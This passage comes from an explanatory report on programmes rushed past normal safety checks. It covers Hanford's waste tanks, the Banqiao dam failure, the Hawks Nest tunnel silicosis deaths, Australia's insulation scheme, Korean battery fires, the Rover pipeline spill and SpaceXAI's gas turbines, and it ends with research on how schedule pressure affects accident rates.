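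Plutonium production continued after both the river contamination and the explosion. Mayak's first reactor ran until June 1987, nearly thirty years after the tank blew up. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The explosion is usually named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on public maps, because Mayak's own town was secret and did not appear on them.

### Hanford's waste tanks

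The United States set up the Hanford works in Washington State in 1943, when its leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The first reactor started in September 1944, and eleven months later an American aircraft dropped a bomb containing Hanford plutonium on Nagasaki.

As at Mayak, no outside regulator reviewed the plans for waste. The builders treated storage as temporary and put the most dangerous liquid in underground tanks. Each tank was a concrete shell with a single liner of carbon steel. Stainless steel would have resisted the acidic waste better, but it was scarce during the war, so the operators neutralised the acid with lye to protect the carbon steel. This increased the volume of waste and made some metals settle out as sludge, which is now difficult to remove.

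Chip.pl's *Szkło z radioaktywnych odpadów. Nie zgadniesz, gdzie trafi paskudna spuścizna USA* (2026), an article in a Polish technology magazine, attributes the problem at Hanford partly to tanks built in haste and to an assumption that later generations would deal with the waste. Wartime haste is only part of the explanation, because builders finished 64 of the 149 single-shell tanks by 1944 and added the other 85 between 1946 and 1964. They had time to choose a better design after the war but kept building tanks with one liner.

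Operators at Hanford suspected leaks as early as the 1950s. Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford nuclear cleanup gets federal budget bump* (2026) reports that about a third of the site's 177 tanks leak and that they have lost at least a million gallons of radioactive liquid. Some of it has seeped into the aquifer 200 feet below and then into the Columbia River, about seven miles away. That third probably includes tanks that leaked in the past but now hold little liquid, because workers have pumped most of the liquid from the single-shell tanks into 28 newer double-shell tanks.

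In 2012 the Energy Department also found waste leaking through the inner wall of one of the newer tanks, probably because of a construction fault, according to The Herald's *Hanford waste storage tanks continue to deteriorate*. The outer wall gave the department time to respond before the waste reached the soil.

So far the main measurable harm from the tanks has been financial. The department's latest estimate puts the cost of cleaning up the whole site at $364 billion to $589 billion, with active work continuing through 2086, according to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*. The department has spent $65 billion so far, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. Earlier estimates were $107 billion in 2016 and $323 billion to $677 billion in 2019, according to EPA (2025).

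Some of this cost comes from later decisions. GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* attributes part of it to a dispute between the Energy Department and Washington State over which rules apply to the waste. The state wanted the department to turn the tank waste into glass, but setting some of the less radioactive liquid in a concrete-like grout could save billions of dollars. The department also started building the treatment works before engineers had finished the design. According to The Herald's editorial *Latest Hanford cleanup plan must be scrutinized* (2024), the department wasted $4 billion on a part of the project that it abandoned in 2012 because of safety defects.

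The original legal deadline for turning all the tank waste into glass was 2019, but the first treatment plant did not start until October 2025. Congress approved $3.2 billion for Hanford in 2026, about half of the $6.15 billion that Washington State thinks the site needs to meet its legal obligations. At $3.2 billion a year, paying even the lower estimate of the remaining cost would take about 114 years, ignoring inflation.

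None of this slowed the original programme, because the costs came too late. If a planner in 1945 had correctly predicted a bill of $400 billion in today's money, due on average a century later, its present value at a discount rate of 3% a year would have been about $21 billion (400 ÷ 1.03<sup>100</sup>). The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money. A planner who feared losing the war would have accepted that bill, and planners in the 1940s did not have to estimate it.

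But better tanks would not have avoided the whole cost, because any method of making plutonium at the time would have left radioactive waste, reactors to dismantle and contaminated buildings. The $364 billion to $589 billion covers cleanup of the entire programme, and only part of it, of unknown size, comes from bypassing review.

### The Banqiao and Shimantan dams

After severe floods in 1949 and 1950, the Chinese government began building dams in the basin of the Huai River, in central China. Workers finished Banqiao, an earth dam in Henan Province, in 14 months. Cracks soon appeared in the dam and its sluice gates, which let water out. In 1955 and 1956 workers repaired the dam and raised it by nearly ten feet, following Soviet specifications, and people began to call it the "Iron Dam".

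According to a 1995 Human Rights Watch account of the disaster, Banqiao was designed to survive a 1,000-year flood and the smaller Shimantan dam a 500-year flood. A 1,000-year flood has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, so a single dam built to that standard has about a 2% chance of facing a bigger flood in 23 years. But if a country builds 100 such dams on rivers that flood independently, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that at least one of them will face a bigger flood. The designers had only short rainfall records, so their estimate of a 1,000-year flood was largely a guess.

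The build-out sped up in 1958 with the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Local officials built more than 100 dams in the region in about two years, because the party's main policy aim was to store water. Chen Xing, a leading hydrologist, warned that they were neglecting river dredging, dikes and the channels that carry floodwater away, and that the water would have nowhere to go if a dam failed.

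According to Human Rights Watch, Chen designed the Suya Lake dam in 1958 with twelve sluice gates, but a provincial official called the design "too conservative" and cut the number to five. Party officials denounced Chen as a "right-wing opportunist element" and removed him from his job. The best-known version of the story places the dispute over the gates at Banqiao. That dam also had five gates, which may be why the two were confused.

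Suya Lake survived the 1975 storm only because workers had finished remedial work eight days earlier. Chen's broader warning about floodwater with nowhere to go applied directly to what happened at Banqiao.

By 1975 officials had authorised Banqiao's operators to store 32 million cubic metres more water than the dam's design allowed. At Shimantan, workers had added 1.9 metres of earth to the top of the dam so the reservoir could hold more. People had settled on land that earlier governments had left empty for floods.

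A typhoon reached southern Henan on 5 August 1975 and dropped 448 millimetres of rain in ten hours, about 40% more than the previous record. Banqiao's operators opened the gates, but silt partly blocked them. According to The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* (2019), the authorities had also told the operators not to leave the gates fully open because land downstream was already flooding. On 6 August more rain raised the reservoir over two metres above its safe level, and the telephone lines failed.

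On the evening of 7 August, local leaders met to discuss which dams were in danger. They did not discuss Banqiao, because they believed it could not fail. Workers stood waist-deep in water on top of the Banqiao dam, trying to repair it. Around 1 a.m. on 8 August, the water washed the dam away. An earth dam rarely survives water flowing over its top for long, because the water carries off the soil. Shimantan failed soon afterwards, and 62 dams in all collapsed in the storm.

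When the Banqiao dam broke, it released about 600 million cubic metres of water in five or six hours. The outflow peaked at about 78,800 cubic metres per second, six times the peak flow into the reservoir, so the dam made a severe flood much worse for people downstream.

The dam's five gates could release about 1,760 cubic metres per second when fully open, while the river delivered up to 13,000. Twelve gates of the same size would have released about 4,200, still less than a third of the peak inflow. But when the dam failed, the water was only about 30 centimetres above the wall on top of it, and the extra 32 million cubic metres of storage that officials had authorised equalled about five hours of flow through the five gates. The storm was far beyond what the dam's designers had planned for, but lower storage, clear gates and an earlier release might together have been enough to save the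 dam.

### Why the death estimates differ

Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to 230,000. A 1989 book from China's water ministry gave 85,600, but the ministry printed only 1,500 copies. In the second volume, published in 1992, the ministry reduced the figure to 26,000 drowned and called the earlier number an error. Human Rights Watch notes that the ministry gave no reason for the change, and that the second volume appeared shortly before a vote on the Three Gorges dam, a far larger project on the Yangtze.

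Eight senior government advisers published the estimate of 230,000 in 1987. They probably had access to internal documents, but they were also leading opponents of the Three Gorges dam and did not explain how they reached the number.

The estimates differ partly because of which deaths are counted. The lower figures appear to cover people who drowned, while Human Rights Watch thinks most of the additional 145,000 deaths came from disease and hunger in the following weeks. Those weeks were certainly deadly. On 13 August two million people were still trapped by water. By 17 August 1.13 million had fallen ill, and more than half of the airdropped food had landed in the flood. But the number of people who fell ill does not show how many died.

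The lowest figure, 26,000, looks too low even for drownings. By one account, about half of the 36,000 people in Wencheng commune died, which would be more than two-thirds of that total. *The World's Most Catastrophic Dam Failures* (Si, 1998), the most detailed account, gives 85,000 deaths. This matches the ministry's first figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because Si, a journalist writing under a pseudonym, took the number from the government. The evidence therefore supports a toll in the tens of thousands from the flood itself, and an unknown but possibly larger number afterwards.

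An early warning would have saved many people. Officials ordered the evacuation of Shahedian, a town just below the dam, and 827 of its 6,000 people (about 14%) died. Wencheng received no evacuation order. The land and the depth of the water may explain part of the difference in death rates, but Shahedian was closer to the dam.

Five days after the collapse, the government flew Chen over the flooded area. He told its leaders they would have to blow up some of the surviving barriers to drain the water, and he directed the work two days later. The new Banqiao dam, finished in 1993, corrected the design with gates that can release more than eight times as much water as the old ones.

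### How secrecy affected the harm and the response

Secrecy directly increased the harm on the Techa. Villagers who did not know what was in the river had no reason to stop drinking from it, and could not demand clean wells or connect their illnesses with the plant. The Chinese government discouraged other engineers from criticising the dams by punishing Chen, though it did not hide Banqiao's existence. On the night of the failure, broken telephone lines and faith in the "Iron Dam" probably mattered more than secrecy.

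After an accident, secrecy mainly kept other people from learning from it. Chinese newspapers in August 1975 praised soldiers for saving other dams and did not mention Banqiao or Shimantan. The government kept its documents on the disaster secret until 2005. Human Rights Watch argues that open debate might have prevented the disaster by giving Chen's warnings a hearing. This claim is plausible but can't be tested, and the organisation campaigns for free expression. China stopped approving new railways after a 2011 train crash that passengers described online, but few people outside Henan knew enough about the 1975 dam failures to demand a similar response.

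The United States helped keep the Kyshtym explosion secret. The Central Intelligence Agency had reports of it by about 1960 but did not release them until the 1970s, so the public near Hanford did not know that a tank of nuclear waste could explode. In 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the Energy Department to identify Hanford tanks that could release waste through rising heat or pressure. The Soviet accident was probably not the only reason for the order, because concern about Hanford's own tanks was already growing.

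In Hanford's first years, workers dissolved fuel soon after it left the reactors, before much of the radioactive iodine had decayed, and large amounts escaped into the air. The government kept this secret, and residents could not ask for a health study until it made thousands of pages of records public in 1986. A federally funded study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease. In 1989, the Energy Department signed an agreement with Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency that set legal deadlines for the clean-up and, for the first time, allowed outsiders to go to court if the department did too little.

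Publicity alone did not change Hanford. In 1973 a single tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over several weeks. Newspapers reported the leak, but the plant kept producing plutonium until 1987.

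## What went wrong in energy programmes that were rushed past normal checks?

Civilian energy programmes are better documented than secret plutonium plants, because injured workers can sue, reporters can visit the site and parliaments can hold inquiries. The five programmes here range from a hydropower tunnel of 1930 to the gas turbines that power an AI data centre today. Something went wrong in all five, although other energy projects have been built just as fast without a known accident. In each case, one can ask which check was missing and whether it would have prevented the harm.

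### Silica dust in the Hawks Nest tunnel

In the spring of 1930 the Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation began a three-mile tunnel through Gauley Mountain in West Virginia to carry water from the New River to a power station downstream, according to WHYY's *Before black lung, The Hawks Nest Tunnel disaster killed hundreds*. Drilling started only 18 days after the state gave its final approval, according to *Hawks Nest* (2024).

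The mountain was mostly sandstone, 90% to 97% of it silica, a raw material for glass and smelting. When Union Carbide learned how pure the silica was, it widened the tunnel from 36 feet to 42 to extract more. This meant crews had to remove about 36% more rock per foot of tunnel, since (42/36)<sup>2</sup> is about 1.36.

Drilling into rock that contains silica produces fine dust. The smallest particles travel deep into the lungs, which cannot clear them, and scar tissue builds up until the person can no longer take in enough oxygen. This disease, silicosis, usually takes ten years or more to develop, but the dust at Hawks Nest was so thick that some men died within a year. Drillers can suppress most of the dust by running water through the drill, but the contractor, Rinehart and Dennis, mostly drilled dry to meet its deadline.

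Eyewitnesses reported that crews in the tunnel used wet drilling only when inspectors visited, according to The Synergist's *The Hawks Nest Tunnel Disaster* (2019). If they were right, the crews had the equipment to drill safely, and the inspections did little except give the companies a clean record. Mine-safety rules probably did not apply, because the work legally counted as drilling rather than mining, even though Union Carbide could keep and use the silica.

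The number of men who died from work on the Hawks Nest Tunnel is unknown. Union Carbide put it at 109, according to the encyclopedia article *Hawks Nest Tunnel disaster*. e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia, gives three higher figures: 476 from House of Representatives hearings in 1936, as many as 764 from the epidemiologist Martin Cherniack in 1986, and close to 1,000 from a federal study in 2002. Local records missed some deaths, partly because many workers were Black men from other southern states who went home or moved on when they became ill. The company's figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Roughly 3,000 men worked underground, so Cherniack's estimate would mean that about a quarter of them died. Union Carbide also reported that 80% of the workers fell ill, left or died within six months, but that figure includes ordinary turnover as well as silicosis.

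Dry drilling saved the builders time. The deaths did not stop the work, and Union Carbide had its tunnel by 1932, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Martin Cherniack on America's Worst Industrial Disaster*. The two companies faced 538 lawsuits and settled for a total of $200,000, or about $370 per suit. The largest trial ended in a hung jury, with evidence of jury tampering.

### Australia's home insulation programme

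In February 2009 the Australian government announced it would pay for ceiling insulation in private homes. The programme cost A$2.7 billion and was part of a A$42 billion stimulus package to counter the global financial crisis, according to The Conversation's *Royal Commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government's program*. The government planned from the start to move fast because it wanted to create jobs quickly.

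Almost anyone could set up as an installer. The government offered an easily obtained rebate and in effect left start-up companies to oversee their own work, according to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*. The government first planned to require training for every installer, but later accepted untrained workers if they had a trained supervisor. Only South Australia licensed insulation installers. Elsewhere, only general workplace-safety law applied, according to the commission's findings as quoted by Crikey, an Australian news site. According to The Canberra Times' *Risky business*, the federal government could have asked the states to run the programme or help with it, but they played little part.

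Some of the insulation was foil, which conducts electricity. Installers stapled it across the ceiling joists, and a metal staple that went through a live cable could electrify the whole sheet. This danger was on record before the Australian programme began. A royal commission heard that officials knew foil had killed people in New Zealand but still allowed it, according to SBS's *Foil dangers overlooked in pink batts mess*. SBS reports three deaths there, and New Zealand government pages report four or five over different periods.

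Four young installers died in the insulation program, the first in October 2009. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reports that three were electrocuted and one died of heat exhaustion, and that there were 224 house fires. Two of the electrocuted men were laying foil and the third was laying fibreglass. A ban on foil alone would not have prevented all three deaths, but requiring installers to switch off the power first probably would have. The government banned metal staples after the first death but did not suspend foil until February 2010, after the last death.

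Installers insulated more than a million homes, and there were about two fires for every 10,000 homes. Defenders of the programme argue that insulation was already dangerous work and that critics ignored how much of that work the programme paid for. Independent Australia's *HIP Royal Commission submission part 5* compares the four deaths with 417 fatalities in the four years before the programme. But it concedes that nobody knows how many of those 417 people were working on home insulation, so the comparison cannot show whether the risk per house rose or fell. Even if the risk fell, a cheap precaution would have removed the cause of the electrocutions.

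The government closed the programme on 19 February 2010, about a year after announcing it and nearly two years before it was due to end. It never reopened. The government then had to pay for safety inspections of houses that installers had already finished.

In 2014 the royal commissioner, Ian Hanger, identified seven failings in the programme's design and implementation. He concluded that none of the four deaths would have occurred if the government had designed and run the programme properly, according to The Conversation's *Tragic accidents by design*. He blamed haste as well as poor design. The government that appointed him had attacked the programme while in opposition, so his conclusions call for some caution, but the facts about licensing and foil do not depend on his judgement.

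### South Korea's grid batteries

South Korea subsidised large batteries that store solar power, wind power or cheap night-time electricity for later use, giving their owners bonus renewable-energy certificates and lower tariffs. Installations passed 900 megawatts in 2018, according to market data in pv magazine (2019). There were 28 battery fires between 2017 and 2019, according to pv magazine's *What's behind South Korea's battery fire accidents* (2023). The country had roughly 1,500 installations, so nearly 2% of them caught fire within about two years.

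A lithium-ion cell that overheats can start chemical reactions that produce more heat. The heat then sets off the same reactions in neighbouring cells, so a fault in one cell can destroy a whole building full of batteries. *Failure Event*, an entry in the battery accident database of EPRI, an American research institute, describes a fire in Wando in January 2019 that burned 1,200 battery modules but hurt no one. The fire department put the damage at 1.8 billion won (about $1.6 million).

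Nineteen experts met in January 2019 for the first official inquiry and spent five months examining 23 fires, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. They found inadequate protection against electrical faults, poor control of moisture, dust and salt, careless installation, and control systems from different suppliers that did not work well together. They also found some manufacturing defects in the batteries but put most of the blame on the other problems. On that account, the checks on installation and operation were the weak ones.

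More battery fires followed. At Yesan in August 2019, a fire broke out two days after operators raised the charging limit from 70% to 95%, according to EPRI. In 2020, a second panel blamed the later fires on faulty batteries combined with charging above 95%, according to CDRInfo's *Investigators Blame Faulty batteries for ESS Fires in South Korea*. In response, the government capped charging at 80% to 90% of capacity and required black boxes to preserve evidence of future accidents.

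The two panels do not necessarily contradict each other, because a flawed cell could be more likely to fail in a damp, badly wired room. But the government had chosen the investigators while promoting the technology. Im's doctoral dissertation, *Social Construction of the ESS Fires in Korea*, criticises the inquiries for this lack of independence and for concentrating on technical flaws. An insurer separately hired the testing company DNV GL to investigate one large fire. DNV GL's *South Korean energy storage facilities must focus more on monitoring and prevention* (2019) reports that its engineers traced the root cause and found that weak monitoring made small failures more likely to become large ones.

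The fires led to a near fleet-wide shutdown. During the first inquiry, the government asked public institutions, large facilities and other users to switch off their batteries and ordered several manufacturers to suspend production, according to BEST Magazine, a battery-industry publication. One of the manufacturers, Samsung SDI, told investors that its sales had fallen sharply.

The halt to new projects ended with the inquiry in June 2019, but the market did not recover that year. An analyst at BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, told pv magazine that South Korea would probably install about 500 megawatt-hours in 2019, a quarter of the 2018 total. A five-month halt alone would have cut a year's installations by about 40%. The larger fall suggests that customers, lenders or insurers had also lost confidence, although the 2019 figure was a forecast.

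### Drilling fluid from the Rover pipeline

The Rover gas pipeline went through a full environmental review. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017), which approves American gas pipelines that cross state lines, prepared an environmental impact statement for the 711-mile route. In that review, Rover promised to drill using only non-toxic bentonite clay and water, according to Energy Policy Update's *Rover Pipeline HDD spill investigation* (2017). FERC approved the pipeline in February 2017, and its owner, Energy Transfer Partners, hoped to start shipping gas that summer.

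To take a pipeline under a river, a crew drills a long, shallow arc from one bank to the other. The crew pumps fluid into the hole under pressure to carry out the cuttings and keep the walls from collapsing. If the pressure is too high for the surrounding ground, the fluid escapes through cracks and may come up somewhere else.

On 13 April 2017 Rover reported a drilling fluid spill near the Tuscarawas River in Ohio. About two million gallons covered 6.5 acres of wetland in the state's highest category, according to *FERC Stops New Horizontal Drilling on Ohio Pipeline After Wetlands Spill*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The clay in the fluid is harmless to touch, but a thick layer smothers plants and aquatic animals.

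On 10 May FERC staff barred Rover from starting any new horizontal drilling. Crews could finish holes they had already begun, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ohio EPA concerns lead FERC to partially halt work on Rover Pipeline* (2017). FERC commissioners LaFleur and Honorable (2017) write in *Joint Statement* that Rover also had to hire an outside consultant, working under FERC's direction, to find the cause of the spill and plan how to prevent another.

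Argus Media, an energy news service, reported that the ban lasted six months, while Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Finalizes New HDD Guidelines 2 Yrs After Rover Pipe Incident* dates its end to December 2017, nearly seven months after the order. The ban applied only to the Rover project, unlike the halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. Rover opened part of the pipeline while the ban was still in force.

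The new precautions did not solve the problem at the Tuscarawas. In January 2018 Rover lost about 200,000 more gallons of fluid while drilling a second hole under the river, and Ohio's environmental agency asked FERC to stop the work, according to Reuters (2018). FERC did so. The company said that it had followed its approved plan and that no fluid had spilled. The second claim may be true, since fluid can be lost underground without reaching the surface.

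The first spill is established because Rover reported it, but the claims about what was in the fluid are allegations. FERC's enforcement office concluded that Rover had intentionally and routinely added diesel fuel and other unapproved substances, failed to monitor the site adequately and disposed of contaminated mud improperly. The commission ordered the company to explain why it should not pay a $40 million penalty. If the allegations are correct, Rover broke the promise it had made in the environmental review.

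### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, so quickly that it brought in its own gas turbines to power them. At its first site, it ran as many as 35 turbines without air permits, according to the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation that later sued the company. The company then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI Data Centre*.

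Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. At the request of TIME magazine, researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024. They found that the average had risen by 3% and peak levels near the data centre by 79%. The average is the better guide to long-term exposure because weather can strongly affect peaks.

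The company did the same on a larger scale just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the plant powers Colossus 2, the largest operating data centre in the country. Under the Clean Air Act, building a major source of air pollution first requires a permit, which sets the pollution controls the plant must have. But in July 2025 Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it considered the turbines "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The plant had at least 27 turbines in April 2026, according to the lawsuit, and 69 by August.

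The usual control for nitrogen oxides is selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn most of them into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had it in late July, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026).

The turbines may also not be temporary. The firm that leases them spreads their cost over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data centre could last 18 years (Lee, 2026, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*). SpaceXAI said in July 2026 that it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). The state limits temporary turbines to 12 months, but it has given some of them five more months because the permanent ones are late (Mississippi Today,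 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

#### Measured and modelled pollution

The best evidence of pollution comes from satellites. Lee used two of them and found that the turbines had raised local nitrogen dioxide by about half as their number grew, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people, most of them Black, live in the affected area. Two-thirds of the area's residents are in Tennessee, although Mississippi decided to allow the turbines. A satellite measures all the gas between the ground and the top of the atmosphere, so the amount people breathe may have risen by a different proportion. The area has no official ground monitor that could measure that amount.

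Other researchers estimated the plant's emissions using a NASA satellite instrument that takes hourly measurements. *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level* (Myers, 2026) reports their estimate that emissions have averaged about 19 times the level in the state permit since February 2026. That permit covers the permanent turbines, so the comparison shows how much dirtier the temporary turbines are but does not by itself prove a violation.

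WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* reports that the turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. The NAACP says the plant could emit over 5,000 tons a year, up from the 1,700 tons it alleged for the first 27 turbines. Both figures are estimates of potential emissions, and actual emissions may be much lower.

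The evidence on health is weaker. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) released a study that modelled particle pollution from the 41 planned permanent turbines, and the NAACP gives the result as $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. The law centre represents the NAACP in court, and the figure is a projection rather than a count of people who became ill. It is also for the plant that did get a permit, so if it is roughly right, review would have reduced the harm in Southaven but not ended it.

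#### Rulings up to November 2026

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines of this kind need a state permit before they run. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that thermal drone footage later showed unpermitted turbines still running. Mississippi stood by its exemption. On 10 March the state issued an air permit for the permanent turbines, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House, according to Wittenberg (2026) in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines on 14 April. It wants the court to shut them down until they have permits, require the best available controls and impose daily penalties, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

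The Justice Department asked in June to join the NAACP's suit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines and have it dismissed, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the suit. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), on 30 October she also rejected the company's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air plan, partly because they do not move, and are not meant to, while they operate.

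The judge had not yet decided whether the company broke the law, so the violation remained an allegation. She had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before a trial. The state agency replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. At a hearing on 9 and 10 November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). On 30 November, the federal government asked for permission to appeal against the refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). No regulator or court had ordered the turbines to stop.

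The state did act over water. In July its inspectors confirmed that the company had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. At one site they found no protection around the storm drains. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, equal to 244 days of a single violation at the maximum of $25,000 a day. It plans to spend $20 billion on the data centre, so the fines would add about 0.03% to the cost, and a company that expected to gain even a few days by starting early would find them worth paying.

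### Which checks would have prevented the harm?

The missing check mattered most in Australia, where the danger was known and the precaution was cheap. An electrician who reviewed the programme for an afternoon would probably have suggested turning off the power. The programme could have trained each installer once without the delay of checking a million ceilings.

A permit review would also have made a large difference in Southaven. The turbines there polluted during normal operation, so engineers could have calculated the emissions in advance and required controls on all 69 instead of 14. The company would have had to wait for the permit, and perhaps for the equipment, which is presumably why it preferred trailers.

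At Hawks Nest, a longer review before construction would have helped much less. The builders already had the state's approval, and even an excellent study of the tunnel's route or its effect on the river might not have covered drilling methods. Dry drilling clearly caused the deaths, but the failure was in enforcement. The men needed inspectors who arrived unannounced, measured the dust and could stop the work.

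The Korean fires are harder to classify. Ordinary building inspections could have caught bad wiring and damp battery rooms, but probably not the combination of flawed cells and high charging, which took experts two inquiries to identify even though they could take the burned systems apart. A slower build-out might have helped more, because there would have been fewer batteries to burn or switch off when the first fires came.

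Rover is the clearest case of harm that a review did not prevent. FERC completed the full study and obtained a sensible promise about the drilling fluid, but the fluid still came up in the wetland. Better ground surveys or closer pressure monitoring might have reduced the spill. Random sampling could have detected any diesel in the fluid, but even pure clay and water would have smothered the wetland.

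## Is it speed or missing oversight that raises the accident rate?

At Hawks Nest the contractor drilled dry to save time, and inspectors did not stop it. Like most of the cases so far, it involved both speed and missing oversight, so it is impossible to tell from the deaths how much each contributed. Economists have tried to separate their effects by finding workplaces where one changed while the other stayed roughly the same.

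### How a tight schedule makes a site more dangerous

Builders usually finish sooner by overlapping jobs they would otherwise do one after another, which puts more crews in the same space. Doubling the number of crews from four to eight raises the number of pairs that can get in each other's way from 6 to 28.

Jacobs's *Technical Report Details Safety Risks in Data Center Construction*, which draws on a compliance company's report, describes electricians at data-centre sites starting to energise switchgear and backup power systems while other trades are still working nearby. Anyone who wrongly thinks a circuit is dead can get a shock or severe burns. In June 2025 a 25-year-old worker died after an apparent electrocution at a data-centre site in Fayetteville, Georgia. His parents allege in a lawsuit that a contractor had not grounded cables properly.

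Long shifts and inexperienced workers add to the danger, as they did in the wartime factories. Untested equipment does too, as it did with South Korea's grid batteries.

Managers could offset these hazards with wider safety margins, but schedule pressure tends to erode them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of how this happens, based on several decades of research on industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø laboratory. It describes work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an intolerable workload and a possible accident. Managers avoid bankruptcy by demanding more output for less money, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job, and both pressures push work towards the accident boundary. People try small variations in how they work and keep those that save time or effort, so they can drift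 a long way towards that boundary without ever deciding to be unsafe.

Crews get little warning. A hazardous plant usually has several layers of protection, so a crew that neglects one sees no bad result, and that layer can decay unnoticed. Whether the neglect is dangerous depends on what other people have done to the other layers.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added weight to the vessel, trucks carried excess loads, and too many passengers came aboard. Managers had moved the ship to a route with a different type of berth and put its crew under time pressure. People in separate departments made these decisions, mostly to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole situation.

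On this account, speed and oversight both change the safety margin. A deadline moves the work towards the boundary, and a safety campaign moves it back, but only while the campaign lasts. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show workers where the boundary was than to add margin, which they tend to use up. He also warned that regulators would fall behind a fast-changing industry, since American agencies typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed rules. A three-year build-out would be over before such a rule appeared.

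Most of Rasmussen's evidence came from accident investigations, which leave out companies that faced the same pressure but did not drift into unsafe practices. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the behaviour he described, but it starts from his assumptions, so it shows only that the theory is consistent. Testing the theory requires data from workplaces that had no disaster.

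### Metal prices and injuries in American mines

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used jumps in world metal prices to estimate the effect of production pressure on safety in American mines. A price jump gives a mine a reason to hurry that is unrelated to its safety record. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's supply of almost all the metals studied, so no single mine could move the price. The economists matched quarterly prices for 16 metal ores with the mines' injury, staffing and inspection records between 1983 and 2015. They compared each mine with itself a year earlier and removed changes that affected all mines alike.

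In theory, a price rise could make a mine safer or more dangerous. Charles and colleagues model the number of accidents as a function of output, training and safety equipment. A higher price encourages the mine to raise output, which increases accidents both directly and by taking time away from training. But the higher price also makes safety equipment easier to afford, which prevents some accidents.

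In practice, the first two effects were larger. After a 1% price rise, mines increased their working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter, and their injury rate rose by 0.15%. If the same relationship holds for large changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%, since 2<sup>0.15</sup> is about 1.11. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also became more common. On routine visits, inspectors found 0.13% more violations for each 1% rise in price, and about 0.05% more violations that they blamed on serious negligence by the operator.

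Inexperience explains part of the increase. For each 1% rise in price, injuries rose by about 0.15% among miners with less than six months at the mine, compared with about 0.05% among those who had been there longer. New miners had more accidents partly because there were more of them, but their arrival cannot explain why established miners also got hurt more often.

By contrast, extra money seems to make a workplace slightly safer when the owner has no reason to rush production. If a company owns a silver mine and a gold mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more cash for both but no reason to speed up the gold mine. In such cases, the injury rate at the second mine fell by about 0.02% for each 1% rise in the other metal's price.

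American law requires two routine inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground mines, regardless of metal prices. So if the estimates are right, speed raised the injury rate even where inspections continued.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Charles and colleagues also found that injuries rose by 0.14% while hours rose by 0.33%, which would normally mean fewer injuries per hour. The conflict with the reported rise in the injury rate probably comes from the method. The average mine had fewer than two injuries a quarter and many had none, so the economists added small constants before taking logarithms. As a result, subtracting the percentage change in hours from the percentage change in injuries does not reliably give the change in the rate. A simple count of injuries per hour across all the mines might show a smaller rise, or none. The study also excludes coal,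 and a mine responding to a few months of high prices may behave differently from a builder with a fixed deadline.

In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied how coal mines changed after a disaster at another mine in the same state, when managers had more to fear from an accident. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates at these mines were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. Using standard values for lives and injuries, the economists estimated that the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the extra safety.

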